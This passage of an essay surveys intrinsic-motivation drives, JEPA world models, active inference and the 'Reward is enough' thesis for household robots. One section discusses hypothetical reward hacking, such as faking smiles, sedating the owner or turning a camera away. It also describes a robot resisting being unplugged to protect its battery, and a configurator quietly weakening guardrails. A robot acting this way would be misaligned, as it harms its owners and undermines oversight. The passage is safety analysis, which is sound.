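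The best-known early success of these methods was in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in rooms full of traps. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random play finds a reward only about once in half a million steps. Burda and colleagues' agent scored 8,152 on average, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. With a bonus for errors in predicting the next state instead, the algorithm scored 400. The game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next. The agent learned to keep earning the bonus by going back and forth between two rooms, much as it might keep watching a television that showed random images.

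Without access to the score in Montezuma's Revenge, random network distillation led agents to more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. In Pitfall!, however, the agent found no positive rewards. It also rarely finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, which requires saving two keys for the last doors instead of using them right away. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method handles the consequences of short-term decisions but not long-term plans. Once agents in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they also began jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in their experience.

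Later methods combined or replaced these rewards. *Never Give Up* (2020) multiplied a lifelong novelty score, computed by random network distillation, by one that compares a state only with others in the same episode. Hou and colleagues report that their learning-progress agent took at most 20 million steps to reach scores in Montezuma's Revenge that the other methods needed more than 40 million to reach. Their reimplementation of *Never Give Up* scored nothing in 50 million steps.

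### Empowerment and skills

Empowerment rewards control rather than knowledge. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open at the moment and have not worked out how it would change their lives. The formal definition treats the world as a communication channel that carries a message from the agent's actions to its later observations:

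$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \left[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \right]$$

The first entropy measures how varied the next state $S'$ can be, and the second measures how uncertain $S'$ remains once the action $A$ is known. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does.

If every action has a certain result, this reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot in the middle of a tiled floor can move to four different tiles, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of the four moves run into a wall and leave it where it is. It then has only three possible outcomes, or $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If the robot holds a remote on which every button picks one of eight channels at random, the two entropies are both 3 bits and its empowerment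 is 0. (If it could also leave the remote alone, it would have about 0.72 bits, because it could at least choose between keeping the current channel and probably changing it.)

When outcomes are uncertain, or several actions lead to the same place, a standard algorithm finds the maximum. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions, then raises the probability of actions with distinctive outcomes. In the corner, each move starts at 1/4. Each free move leads to a different tile, which the robot reaches a quarter of the time, while the two blocked moves share an outcome that occurs half the time. The algorithm multiplies the free moves' probabilities by 4 and the blocked moves' by 2, then rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. All three outcomes are now equally likely, and the information has risen from 1.5 bits to the maximum of 1.58.

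To train an agent to seek empowerment, the program uses a world model to estimate the empowerment of each state the agent reaches, and rewards the policy with that estimate. Salge and colleagues note that the calculation needs the effects of interventions, so observed data are enough only if there is no hidden common cause. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of steps planned. A robot with five actions that plans ten steps ahead has almost ten million sequences to compare.

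Salge and colleagues say that empowerment was not designed for exploration. If the robot knows little about its flat but has a lot of control where it stands, its empowerment is high and it has no reason to move. They see empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

Skill discovery applies a similar idea to longer stretches of behaviour. In one version, the program draws a number $z$ from 1 to 50 at the start of an episode and gives it to the policy. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the number from the states the agent visits. The reward is

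$$r^{\text{int}} = \log_2 q(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the right number and $p(z) = 1/50$ is the probability of guessing it by chance. The training step then updates the discriminator to guess better and the policy to be easier to guess. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the reward is 0, and if it is certain, the reward is about 5.64 bits. The policy therefore learns 50 recognisably different ways of behaving. But the differences may be trivial, since a robot could earn the full reward by standing on 50 different tiles.

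### Twenty-four drives in one agent

These drives are difficult to compare across papers because the agents differ in many other ways. Keller and colleagues therefore put 24 drives into the same Dreamer agent. Nine were forms of curiosity, four rewarded visits to rarely seen states, and eleven rewarded control or distinguishable skills.

The drive affected the world model only by changing which data the agent collected, and task rewards did not affect the world model. After exploration, a separate task policy learned each task inside the world model, so the policy's score measures how useful the data and the world model were.

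Keller and colleagues also varied how the agent learned to represent what it observed. The standard Dreamer learns to reconstruct the whole observation from its internal state. Two other versions avoid reconstructing every pixel. One predicts the encoded form of the next observation, and the other matches its internal state to the encoded form of the current one.

Many drives matched task training on the 25 movement tasks, but the best reached only 51% in Craftax, even with five million steps of exploration instead of one million. In Craftax, the agent saw only images instead of sensing its own joints, and many achievements depended on earlier ones. Many of the drives for rare states or for control beat random movement on the movement tasks but not in Craftax. Plain prediction error did very well, though Keller and colleagues did not test it in an environment with a noisy television.

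Images were not the only reason for the gap. In another experiment, agents explored with a two-legged body and then had to stand, walk and run. Keller and colleagues compared their data with data from an agent that had learned only to stand. Curiosity produced the most useful data for walking and running, and drives to visit rare states also held up well when the agents had to rely on images. Drives for control did much worse with images than with joint sensors. Keller and colleagues suspect that the approximations these drives need break down with such complex input. The weak results may therefore be due more to the approximations than to empowerment itself.

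Reconstructing the whole observation generally gave the best results on tasks attempted without practice, both in the movement tasks and in Craftax. But in Craftax, the drives for control did better with the two versions that don't reconstruct pixels.

Keller and colleagues also kept each world model and its data, replaced the task policy with an untrained one, and trained the agent for another 500,000 steps in Craftax. With *Never Give Up*, the agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. The agent that started from scratch would have needed about 3.1 million steps to match that score.

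This comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration. With those included, the curious agent used 5.5 million steps for one task, while the other agent needed 3.1 million. If a second task of similar difficulty could use the same world model, the totals would be about 6 million and 6.2 million, so by this rough estimate the curious agent needs fewer steps overall from the second task onward.

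Simple drives often did as well as complicated ones when averaged over nine combinations of environment and representation. The gain in the table is the improvement over starting from nothing, as a percentage of a fully task-trained agent's score.

| Drive | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Plain prediction error | 17.7% |
| Prediction error in specially learned features | 12.8% |
| Disagreement between models | 19.8% |
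| Random network distillation | 20.1% |
| *Never Give Up* | 23.8% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours, basic version | −1.7% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours, with learned prototypes (Proto-RL) | 25.8% |

Curiosity was the strongest family overall, but a drive to visit rare states produced the largest gain in this comparison. The difference between the last two rows also suggests that the features an agent uses to measure novelty can matter more than the family its drive belongs to.

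In Craftax, more training inside the world model improved the agent's initial score up to a point but made the agent worse at learning from later practice. Keller and colleagues think that the model represented familiar situations accurately and other important ones poorly, so that long training specialized the policy to the situations the model already covered.

In one of their environments, which resembles the household robot's, a simulated arm explored a kitchen for a million steps. After exploring with random network distillation, it could open the microwave every time. No drive enabled it to open the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL led to success with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts. Curiosity gave the arm useful experience of some parts of the kitchen, but not necessarily the parts it would need for later tasks.

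### Curiosity, control and danger

None of this shows what happens when exploring can hurt the agent. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, built a small grid world with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. The agent started in a corner behind a narrow gap and could reach the larger area beyond by a short route across the ice or a longer, more predictable one.

The first agent knew its position exactly and learned by counting what its actions did. It acted for 10,000 steps with each of several drives. With information gain, it discovered the most states but kept slipping from the ice into the lava. With empowerment, it stayed at the start, where it never died and learned almost nothing. With the sum of the two rewards, it explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had learned that it had little control there, so it discovered more states for each death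 than with information gain alone.

The second agent was a Dreamer that learned from images. Mantiuk and colleagues trained it in four kinds of grid, which were predictable or random and harmless or harmful, then tested it on new layouts with an external reward. Novelty and information gain did best in predictable grids, and empowerment did best in random ones. Combinations of information gain and empowerment generally did at least as well as either alone, though the advantage was smaller than for the first agent.

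The agent that sought novelty could earn rewards without going anywhere, because the world model kept changing its internal description of familiar places, which made them count as new. The agent that sought information gain watched randomly moving walls. Mantiuk and colleagues take this as a sign that information gain confuses the two kinds of uncertainty in practice, but a more specific explanation is possible. Their formula for this agent measures how much an observation changes its belief about the current *state*, not about how the world works. With the television, every press takes that belief from 1/8 to certainty, a gain of 3 bits, the same as with prediction error. The expected information gain about the *model* would be zero.

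Empowerment distracted the agent in the opposite way. In predictable grids, the agent settled in open areas away from walls and lava, where it had the most options but little left to learn. In random grids, it had to keep moving to stay in control, so empowerment led it to explore.

### Whether informative action needs an inner drive

Premise 3 is that informative action needs a drive generated inside the agent. Intrinsic rewards clearly help in two situations. One is when the task's reward is so rare that an agent is unlikely to find it by chance, as in Montezuma's Revenge. The other is when the tasks aren't known yet. An agent trained to run forward collected almost no data useful for running backward, while agents driven by disagreement collected data for both.

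But an agent can also learn without such a drive. In 2018, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* made the game learnable by starting each attempt from a carefully chosen point in a recording of successful play. The agent then learned from the game's reward alone. The demonstrator had already done the exploring, much as others had already done the experiments in the recordings that taught Lampinen and colleagues' agents to test causes for themselves. An agent can also move randomly, though this usually works poorly. Random movement provided enough data in a world with 20 states, and in Craftax it did no worse than many of the 24 drives.

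Schmidhuber also argues that it is better to build curiosity in than to leave a learning algorithm to discover it. In theory, a universal algorithm that maximises external reward would discover curiosity wherever it was useful, but this could take an enormous amount of computation, particularly where rewards are rare. On this argument, building curiosity in is more efficient but not strictly necessary.

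Premise 3 is therefore false as a claim about what is possible. Simulations support the weaker claim well: when there is no demonstration to copy and no current task that calls for the information, an agent with a well-chosen intrinsic reward can collect far more useful data than one that moves randomly or trains on a single task. This advantage matters most under Chollet's definition of general intelligence.

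Even the weaker claim depends on choosing the right drive. A robot rewarded for prediction error can get stuck in front of a television, one rewarded for information gain can move into danger, and one rewarded for empowerment can stay in the middle of an empty floor. In an unfamiliar flat, nobody has test scores to show which drive works. A curiosity reward also gives the wiring behind the cooker and the pattern on the wallpaper the same value if the robot can learn equally much from both.

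## Agent designs that join a world model to built-in values

A robot that finds wallpaper and wiring equally interesting needs another way to determine which matters. Its designers can build in a value, a fixed standard for scoring states, so that the robot uses its world model to look for states that score well. Three research programmes have proposed whole agents of this kind. In Yann LeCun's design, the standard is a cost function that training never changes. Song-Chun Zhu's agents have a system of values, and agents based on active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, have a set of observations they prefer to make. All three designs can include curiosity, but only as one drive among several.

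### LeCun's modules and one planning cycle

LeCun's 2022 position paper divides the agent into modules. A perception module estimates the current state from sensor readings. An actor proposes a series of actions, and the world model predicts how they would change that state. A cost module gives each state a single number, which LeCun compares to discomfort, and the agent tries to keep this number low. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the current task.

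The cost of a state $s$ has two parts:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The terms $IC_i$ make up the intrinsic cost, which engineers write by hand. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for mechanical overload, dangerous heat and a low battery, and social ones such as a low cost for human company or for signs of joy in people nearby. Another term can encourage curiosity so that the world model learns from more varied situations. LeCun wants all these terms to be immutable so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour.

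The terms $TC_j$ belong to the critic, which learns to predict intrinsic cost from earlier states. It trains on states retrieved from memory, each paired with the intrinsic cost that followed. If the robot's battery ran out two hours after a low-charge warning, the critic learns to assign a high cost to the warning, so the robot can anticipate the problem without simulating two hours of housework. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, and can raise or lower them to make the agent concentrate on a sub-goal.

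Suppose the tea is ready and the robot has to get it to the table. Perception encodes the kitchen, and the configurator gives more weight to a critic term for the owner having no tea. The actor proposes plans, the world model predicts the states each would lead to, and the cost module adds up the costs of those states. With invented numbers, the result might be as follows.

| Plan | Intrinsic cost | Critic's estimate | Total |
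|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the cup quickly | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Carry the cup slowly | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Leave the cup on the worktop | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The quick plan does badly because the world model predicts that it would spill hot tea on the robot's wiring. The actor can then improve the slow plan. Since every module is differentiable, the actor can calculate how a small change to each movement would change the total cost, and adjust the movements to lower it. The robot carries out only the first movement of the best plan. Then it looks again, in case the owner has stepped in the way, and repeats the cycle.

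Engineers have long controlled machines this way and call it model-predictive control. LeCun's agent differs by learning the world model and part of the cost function. Planning every movement is slow, so the agent can also train an ordinary policy to copy the movements that planning produced. Once it can carry a cup without planning, for example, it can use the world model for an unfamiliar task.

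The configurator is the least developed part, and LeCun calls it the most mysterious. It has to break a task such as making tea into sub-goals that the agent can manage one at a time, but LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn to do this.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Most of what a kitchen camera records is useless for carrying a cup. The steam above the kettle never takes the same shape twice, and a world model that had to predict every pixel would spend much of its capacity on it. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the next observation. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives a compact training objective for one version, which in slightly simplified form is

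$$\lVert P(E(o_k), a_k) - E(o_{k+1}) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(E)$$

The encoder $E$ turns an observation $o_k$ into a list of numbers, its representation. The predictor $P$ uses this representation and the action $a_k$ to predict the representation of the next observation. An encoder that gave every observation the same representation would make the first term zero but would be useless. The second term, $R(E)$, penalises this collapse, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

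Training therefore pushes the encoder to keep as much predictable information as it can and drop the rest. For example, it can drop the shape of the steam while keeping the position of the kettle. But things that are hard to predict may also matter, such as a cat that wanders through the kitchen. LeCun suggests training the system to predict variables that engineers already know to be relevant, which would preserve information about the cat only if the engineers had thought to include it.

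The model has to represent uncertainty about the future. If a car approaches a fork, a useful model should predict a car on the left road or a car on the right road, not something halfway between them. LeCun therefore adds a variable $z$ to the predictor, and each value of $z$ produces a different possible future. This part of the plan is less developed than the rest. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a probabilistic JEPA that researchers had tested only in theory and in toy experiments.

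LeCun also wants to stack JEPAs, with a higher level making coarser, longer-term predictions and setting sub-goals for the level below. For example, a driver can predict the car's exact path for a few seconds, but can also predict arriving at work in about half an hour while ignoring every other car on the way.

### From V-JEPA 2 to RoboJEPA

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested part of this design on real robot arms. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, using a predictor that had to fill in the representations of hidden parts of each clip. They note that these predictions do not directly account for the effects of an agent's actions, so they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering a robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts and had no rewards or task labels.

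A person gives the arm a goal by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The program samples several hundred possible movements, predicts the representation each would produce, and keeps the movements whose predicted representations are closest to the photograph's. It then samples new movements near those, and after ten rounds the arm makes the best movement.

The researchers compared this system with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded demonstrations. They tested both in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot recordings, with ten attempts per task in each. The table shows the average success rates.

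| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

They also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object. In the same laboratory, V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box. This supports predicting representations, at least when planning time is limited.

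These success rates depended partly on human help. For picking and placing, the researchers gave the program three photographs showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The program switched between them after a fixed number of steps. In LeCun's architecture, the configurator is meant to find such intermediate goals. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

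*RoboJEPA*, by Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues at Meta (2026), does not use the intermediate photographs. They kept the encoder fixed and trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, including almost 6,700 hours of recorded actions. Prediction error fell so regularly as computation increased that a curve fitted to the models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two larger ones.

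In a simulated kitchen, models gained abilities in a consistent order. They could move the arm to a position after about $10^{20}$ computing operations of training, and do so while holding an object after about $3 \times 10^{20}$. They began to steer around an obstacle at about $10^{21}$, but only after the researchers trained them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. Pushing an object towards a target took about $10^{22}$ operations.

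The pushing test is the most informative of these for a theory about causes. The arm was in the same position at the start and in the goal photograph, and only the object's position differed. The model had to predict that lowering the arm and pushing would move the object, because copying the arm's final position would not bring it closer to the goal.

The researchers ran the same tasks on a real robot arm with two models that take written instructions, π0-FAST and π0.5. Both models start from networks pretrained on images and text, then learn to imitate robot recordings.

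| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Photograph | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Zholus and colleagues present this comparison only as context, because the models differed in their training and in how they received their goals. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the robot recordings contain few instructions with the word "lift". A planner that receives its goals as photographs doesn't have this weakness. Even so, the largest RoboJEPA model completed the hardest task only about half as often as π0.5.

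More parameters alone may not help much, because the fitted curves suggest the models are already close to the limit of what they can learn from these recordings. Zholus and colleagues expect that further progress will require more varied interaction data. An agent with a curiosity term could in principle collect such data, but people chose the actions in most of the recordings that RoboJEPA learned from.

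Other senses may help too. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) compared two planners in 50 matched scenes, one whose representations include touch and one that used a later version of the V-JEPA encoder. The planner with touch grasped and lifted the object in 43 scenes, and the planner without touch did so in 27. In one scene, the planner without touch squeezed too hard and still did not lift the object high enough.

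These robots have perception, a world model and a simple search for actions, but no intrinsic cost, critic or configurator. Their only cost is the distance from a photograph that somebody else took, so they have an assigned task rather than a drive. The results are good evidence for LeCun's ideas about world models but don't test his ideas about built-in values.

### What AMI Labs has shown

According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build such systems at his own company, AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion. Tech Times also reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the aim of JEPA training but found current models brittle.

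AMI's co-founder Pascale Fung presented this line of research at the ICML conference in July 2026. Her talk, which the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) published in *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, covered V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, a JEPA that trains its encoder and predictor together instead of starting from a pretrained encoder. In September, Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's work on world models, said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Through partnerships, AMI has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. By the autumn of 2026, it had publicly shown research on world models, but not a complete agent of the kind LeCun described in 2022.

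### The argument from driving and housework

LeCun's case for the architecture rests largely on how quickly people learn physical skills. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun pointed out in 2022 that self-driving systems were still much less reliable than people, even after enormous amounts of data from human drivers, millions of simulated trials and hundreds of hand-written rules. A learner doesn't have to skid off a bend to find out that taking it too fast is dangerous, because they can already predict the skid from intuitive physics. LeCun concludes that machines need a similar model of the world before they practise.

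Fung applies the same reasoning to household robots. A robot that hears "clean my room" has to break this into smaller jobs and finally into motor movements, and friction and gravity affect every step. Language models learn about these forces only from descriptions. A made-up fact in a text may do no harm, but a robot that acts on one can hit something. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports a talk in which LeCun also compared quantities of data. He argued that the largest chatbot learns less about the world from all the text on the internet than a child learns by looking around.

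LeCun accepts the argument's conclusion but rejects much of premise 1, that an agent gains causal knowledge only by acting. He thinks that infants learn about solid objects and gravity mostly by observation, and he wants machines to do the same because real-world trials are expensive and dangerous. V-JEPA 2 takes this approach, training on about 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data.

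Progress in language models has weakened part of his case. The 2022 paper said that such models could do only very limited reasoning, and that giving them a new goal on the fly was essentially impossible. People now give them a new goal with each request, and the models plan and use tools over long tasks to fulfil it. Pretrained language and image models are also now used in robotics, where π0.5 did better than RoboJEPA at picking and placing objects.

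The two approaches can also share parts. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added V-JEPA 2's representations to a robot policy that follows written instructions, and raised its success rate by about 7 percentage points on each of two sets of simulated tasks. On a real robot, the combined policy beat the original with a fifth as many demonstrations. This suggests that training on video provides useful information that training on text and still images does not, and that a robot can benefit from this information without LeCun's planner or cost module.

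The argument from efficiency is harder to answer. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, so machines can drive, but they needed far more than 20 hours of practice to learn. The teenager's 20 hours, however, come after 16 or more years of watching, walking, cycling and bumping into things. A fair comparison would count both those years and a network's pretraining.

### Zhu's value-driven agents

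Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, gives values an even larger role. Peng and colleagues proposed the Tong Test to evaluate general agents on five criteria. An agent should handle an unlimited range of tasks, generate its own tasks, have values that agree with people's, understand causes, and have a body, which can be simulated, in a physical and social world. They want to run the test in a virtual environment that keeps producing new situations, and to grade an agent's abilities and values separately.

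An agent without a drive of its own cannot meet the second criterion, so it fails the test however well it does the housework. The test therefore assumes much of what premise 3 is supposed to establish. It could still help determine whether an agent has such a drive, but failing would not show that the agent is bad at anything people want from it.

In January 2024, the institute presented TongTong, an agent built on these ideas. TongTong is a simulated small girl in a virtual home. In demonstrations, the agent straightened a crooked picture, fetched something to stand on when the picture was too high, and wiped up spilled milk, all without being told to. The institute compared the agent's abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old child.

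In these demonstrations the agent notices a problem nobody assigned, as it would have to in the Tong Test's baby and banknote cases. But they don't show that values produced the behaviour, because an engineer could get the same result with separate rules for crooked pictures and spilled milk. A stronger test would put the agent in a home with problems its designers had not foreseen and compare it with a copy that lacked the value system. A comparison to a child's age is also much harder to check than a success rate over a stated number of attempts.

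In the (C, U, V) framework of He and colleagues, C is an agent's cognitive architecture, U its skills and V its values. This framework can also describe the other designs in this section. For example, LeCun's arrangement of modules would belong to C, a learned habit of carrying cups to U, and the intrinsic cost to V. These definitions make claims about such agents easier to state, but experiments are needed to test whether an agent with richer values would learn more.

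### Active inference and AXIOM

An agent built on active inference has a world model that deals in explicit probabilities, and a second probability distribution that describes what it prefers to observe. A robot that "expects" its battery to be full will act to make this come true. For each possible action $a$, the agent calculates the expected free energy, and it favours the action for which this is lowest. Measured in bits, one common form is

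$$G(a) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 P^*(o)\right] - I(o; w \mid a)$$

Here $P^*(o)$ is the probability of an observation $o$ under the agent's preferences, so the first term is high if the action will probably lead to unwelcome observations. The second term is the expected information gain about the world $w$, which curious agents use as a reward. Both terms are in bits, so the agent can weigh them against each other.

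Suppose the robot can boil water with either of two kettles. It knows from long experience that the old one, which has a loose contact, works 70% of the time. The new one works 90% of the time if it is good and 10% of the time if it is faulty, and the robot considers these two cases equally likely. The robot's preferences assign a probability of 0.8 to hot water and 0.2 to cold water.

| | Old kettle | New kettle |
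|---|---|---|
| Chance of hot water | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Cost from preferences | 0.922 bits | 1.322 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.531 bits |
| Expected free energy | 0.922 bits | 0.791 bits |

The robot tries the new kettle, although it is less likely than the old one to produce hot water. If the new kettle fails, the robot thinks it is 90% likely to be faulty. The expected free energy of using it again rises to about 1.75 bits, and the robot goes back to the old one. If the new kettle works, the expected free energy falls to 0.47 bits and the robot keeps using it.

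If the owner is ill and the robot's preference for hot water is much stronger, 0.99 against 0.01, the old kettle has an expected free energy of about 2.0 bits and the new one about 2.8, so the robot doesn't experiment. The design determines exactly when preferences should outweigh curiosity, but the result depends entirely on the numbers someone chose for those preferences.

AXIOM, which researchers at the company VERSES introduced in 2025, applies these ideas to simple video games. Its world model has four parts, which divide the image into objects, sort the objects into types, describe how objects can move, and predict each object's next movement from its type, its distance from other objects and the player's action. The model adds components when existing ones don't fit new data, and regularly merges redundant ones. It doesn't learn by gradually adjusting weights, as neural networks do.

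The researchers tested AXIOM on ten games of their own design, with 10,000 steps of play in each. They compared it with Dreamer and with BBF, a model-free system built to learn from little data. In every game, AXIOM's average total reward was about equal to or higher than that of the other two, and it often reached most of its final performance within 5,000 steps. It had between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with about 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for Dreamer.

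AXIOM is built on the assumption that the world is made of objects, which suited the games' plain coloured shapes. Some of its advantage over Dreamer probably comes from this assumption rather than from active inference. AXIOM learned to predict the game's score and planned for a high score, with information gain as an additional objective. It therefore has a causal model and curiosity but pursues an external reward, so it is weak evidence for built-in values.

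### Goals that nobody intended

All three designs depend on someone specifying the right values. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that LeCun's architecture could lead to controllable, kind machines, but only if someone first solves the hard technical problem of writing an intrinsic cost that reliably produces such motives, which nobody knows how to do.

LeCun's examples show the difficulty of specifying built-in costs. A robot whose cost falls when it sees joy in nearby humans needs a way to detect joy. If the detector responds to smiles, a capable planner may find that showing the owner comedies all day lowers the cost more than doing housework. If the cost rises with human pain, the planner could minimise it by keeping the owner sedated. Simple drives can also cause trouble. A robot with a high cost for an empty battery has a reason to stop its owner from unplugging it, even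 though nobody gave it that goal.

Active inference has a version of this problem because its preferences are about what the agent observes. A robot that prefers to see a clear worktop can tidy up, but it can also turn its camera to the wall above.

LeCun proposes building guardrails into the intrinsic cost, which can include terms for what Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* calls the "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints". The agent evaluates every plan with this cost before acting, so it would reject any plan that it predicts will break a constraint. In an interview quoted in VentureBeat's *three ways ai is learning to understand the physical world*, LeCun said such systems are controllable because their design lets them pursue only the goals that people set.

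This design has an advantage over trusting that training has produced good habits, because engineers can read the list of constraints and add one without retraining the whole agent. But it guarantees only that the agent looks for plans with a low cost, not that the cost expresses what people meant, and Byrnes's objection is about this gap.

The guarantee is also weaker than the word "hard-coded" suggests. The intrinsic cost of a state depends on the perception module's description of it and, for future states, on the world model's prediction, and the agent learns both. If the encoder has learned to ignore the cat, a fixed rule about cats cannot protect it. The configurator, which sets the weights of the intrinsic cost terms, could also reduce a guardrail's weight almost to zero without changing the guardrail itself. LeCun warns that allowing complicated adjustments to these weights could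 make the agent's basic drives hard to control. Immutability also prevents a mistaken cost from being corrected.

Existing systems provide little evidence either way. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA search for a few arm movements that will make the scene match a photograph, which leaves little room for a surprising solution. The objection concerns agents that can plan over days and have many ways to lower a cost.

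### How much of each design is causal

Leaving out pixels doesn't make a model's predictions causal, although Fung describes JEPA models as aiming for causal correctness instead of perfect pixels, according to Leiphone. A JEPA trained only on video of the kitchen on winter mornings would leave out the steam and still predict hot water from the ceiling light. V-JEPA 2's video encoder is predictive in this sense, and a small predictor trained on robot data estimates the effects of interventions.

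That predictor learned from actions other people chose, so its predictions can be skewed by reasons the data don't record. Someone steering an arm may notice that a cup is stuck to the table and avoid pulling it, which leaves the model to train only on pulls that lift the cup. Another problem is that Assran and colleagues define an action as how far the gripper moved between two video frames, not as the command it received. If a cupboard door blocks the arm, the data show a small successful movement instead of a large failed one. RoboJEPA avoids this for some of its robots by using the commands themselves.

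Its success at pushing objects is still good evidence of some causal knowledge. The planner tries randomly sampled movements rather than ones a human operator would have chosen, and a model that had learned only what operators tend to do next would not predict the results of those movements well. But this knowledge is spread over billions of parameters, so an engineer can't take out the part about friction and replace it when the floor is wet.

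AXIOM has more causal structure that people can inspect. It learns from its own actions, and its model records which objects affect each other and at what distance. This helped when the researchers changed the appearance of the objects halfway through a game. AXIOM handled new shapes, but it treated objects in new colours as new types and had to relearn how they moved. Once the researchers made it identify objects by shape alone, it could reuse what it had learned. AXIOM had represented the interactions well enough, but it had not learned on its own that colour didn't affect them.

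The published demonstrations don't establish whether TongTong plans using causal understanding, which is one of the Tong Test's criteria. Fetching a stool to stand on looks like a plan based on causes. To test this, researchers would have to change the mechanism, for instance by making the stool too weak to stand on, and see whether the agent looks for something else.

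## The case that external reward is enough

LeCun, Zhu and Friston give their agents built-in values or preferences. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, all then at DeepMind, argue that a single reward could produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence, because each ability helps an agent collect more reward.

### From hunger to planning

The paper's main example is a squirrel whose only reward is a full stomach. To stay fed, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence all help it earn that reward. The paper doesn't discuss curiosity, but the same reasoning applies, because a squirrel that has explored unfamiliar trees knows where to go when its usual tree is bare.

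Silver and colleagues argue that the natural world is so complicated that even a simple goal requires many abilities. A squirrel looking for nuts has to cope with bending branches, snow, nuts of different shapes, and its own aging and injuries. The researchers also claim that the choice of reward hardly matters. An agent that earned one point for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, build tools, persuade people to help and eventually start a pebble company.

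The next step in the argument is that an agent which is good at collecting reward will have whatever abilities its environment demands, which is nearly true by definition. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat complains that the thesis is so vague as to be almost meaningless, and that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. But the thesis is substantial in one respect, because Silver and colleagues expect abilities to appear that nobody specifically rewarded, whereas anyone can produce a behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour.

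AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, is the proponents' best example. It received no reward until the end of a game of Go, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It still learned new openings and how to play safe when ahead. In chess, the same method led to different skills, such as keeping pieces mobile. However, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and the program could play against itself as often as its computers allowed.

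In an earlier experiment, a simulated body in a poorer environment was rewarded for running forward and collected almost no data that helped it run backward. Silver and colleagues could reply that an empty plain never requires an animal to turn round. That is fair, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a defender can blame any missing ability on too simple an environment.

Another difficulty is that a rich environment forces an agent to learn only if there is no easier way to earn the reward. The paper also describes a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, which would need language to foresee a mess and social skills to get children to make less of one. But the robot could keep the kitchen clean without either ability by locking the door.

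### When the reward almost never comes

Suppose making tea takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, and the robot earns a point only for the finished cup. If it chooses at random, it will succeed about once in $4^{20}$ attempts, or 1.1 trillion. Until it first succeeds, it learns nothing from the reward about how to make tea.

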